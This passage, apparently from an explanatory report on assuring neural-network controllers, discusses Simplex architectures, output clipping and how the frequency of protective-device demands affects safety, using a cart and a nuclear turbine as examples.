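Engineers and regulators have not settled whether a proof over the permitted range lets an assessor ignore the network's internal workings. In the Simplex arrangement that Rushby recommends, the adaptive controller is untrusted by design. The sandbox's advice to assume failure also supports ignoring the internal workings, because evidence that the network is good does not change a safety calculation that already assumes the worst.

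In Rowanhill and colleagues' scheme, the filter leaves a simpler set of network properties to verify, but they still count the network among the components that support safety. Adelard expects some confidence in the AI component even if the system can tolerate all its failures, because a component that almost never gives the right answer isn't worth installing.

These positions can be reconciled. For the cart, the remaining properties would include that the network can't delay the loop or corrupt the clip, and an engineer can show this without knowing what the network has learned. The engineer does have to test the network to show that it is useful, but if that evidence is wrong, the cart is slow and still stays off the wall.

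The network's quality matters more when it affects how often a protective device has to act. The three nuclear regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine might then trip more often without good reason and cause more reactor shutdowns, each of which relies on the protection system. Suppose a protective device fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. It will fail about once in a thousand years if it has to act once a year, but about once in three years if a poor network makes it act every day.

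A safety filter or a Simplex back-up can create this problem, so an assessor has another reason to ask how often the network triggers an intervention. Clipping λ avoids it, because no value between 2 and 3 can trigger the cart's brake while the push, motor and sensors behave as assumed.

Where the wall is concerned, an assessor could therefore reasonably treat the cart's network as untrusted, provided the clip and the network's isolation have passed inspection. But if the designer permits values of λ that are safe only for short moves, such as 10, the cart's safety depends on what the network has learned. Neither the sandbox group nor Adelard knows of a way to show that a network is as reliable as conventional safety software.
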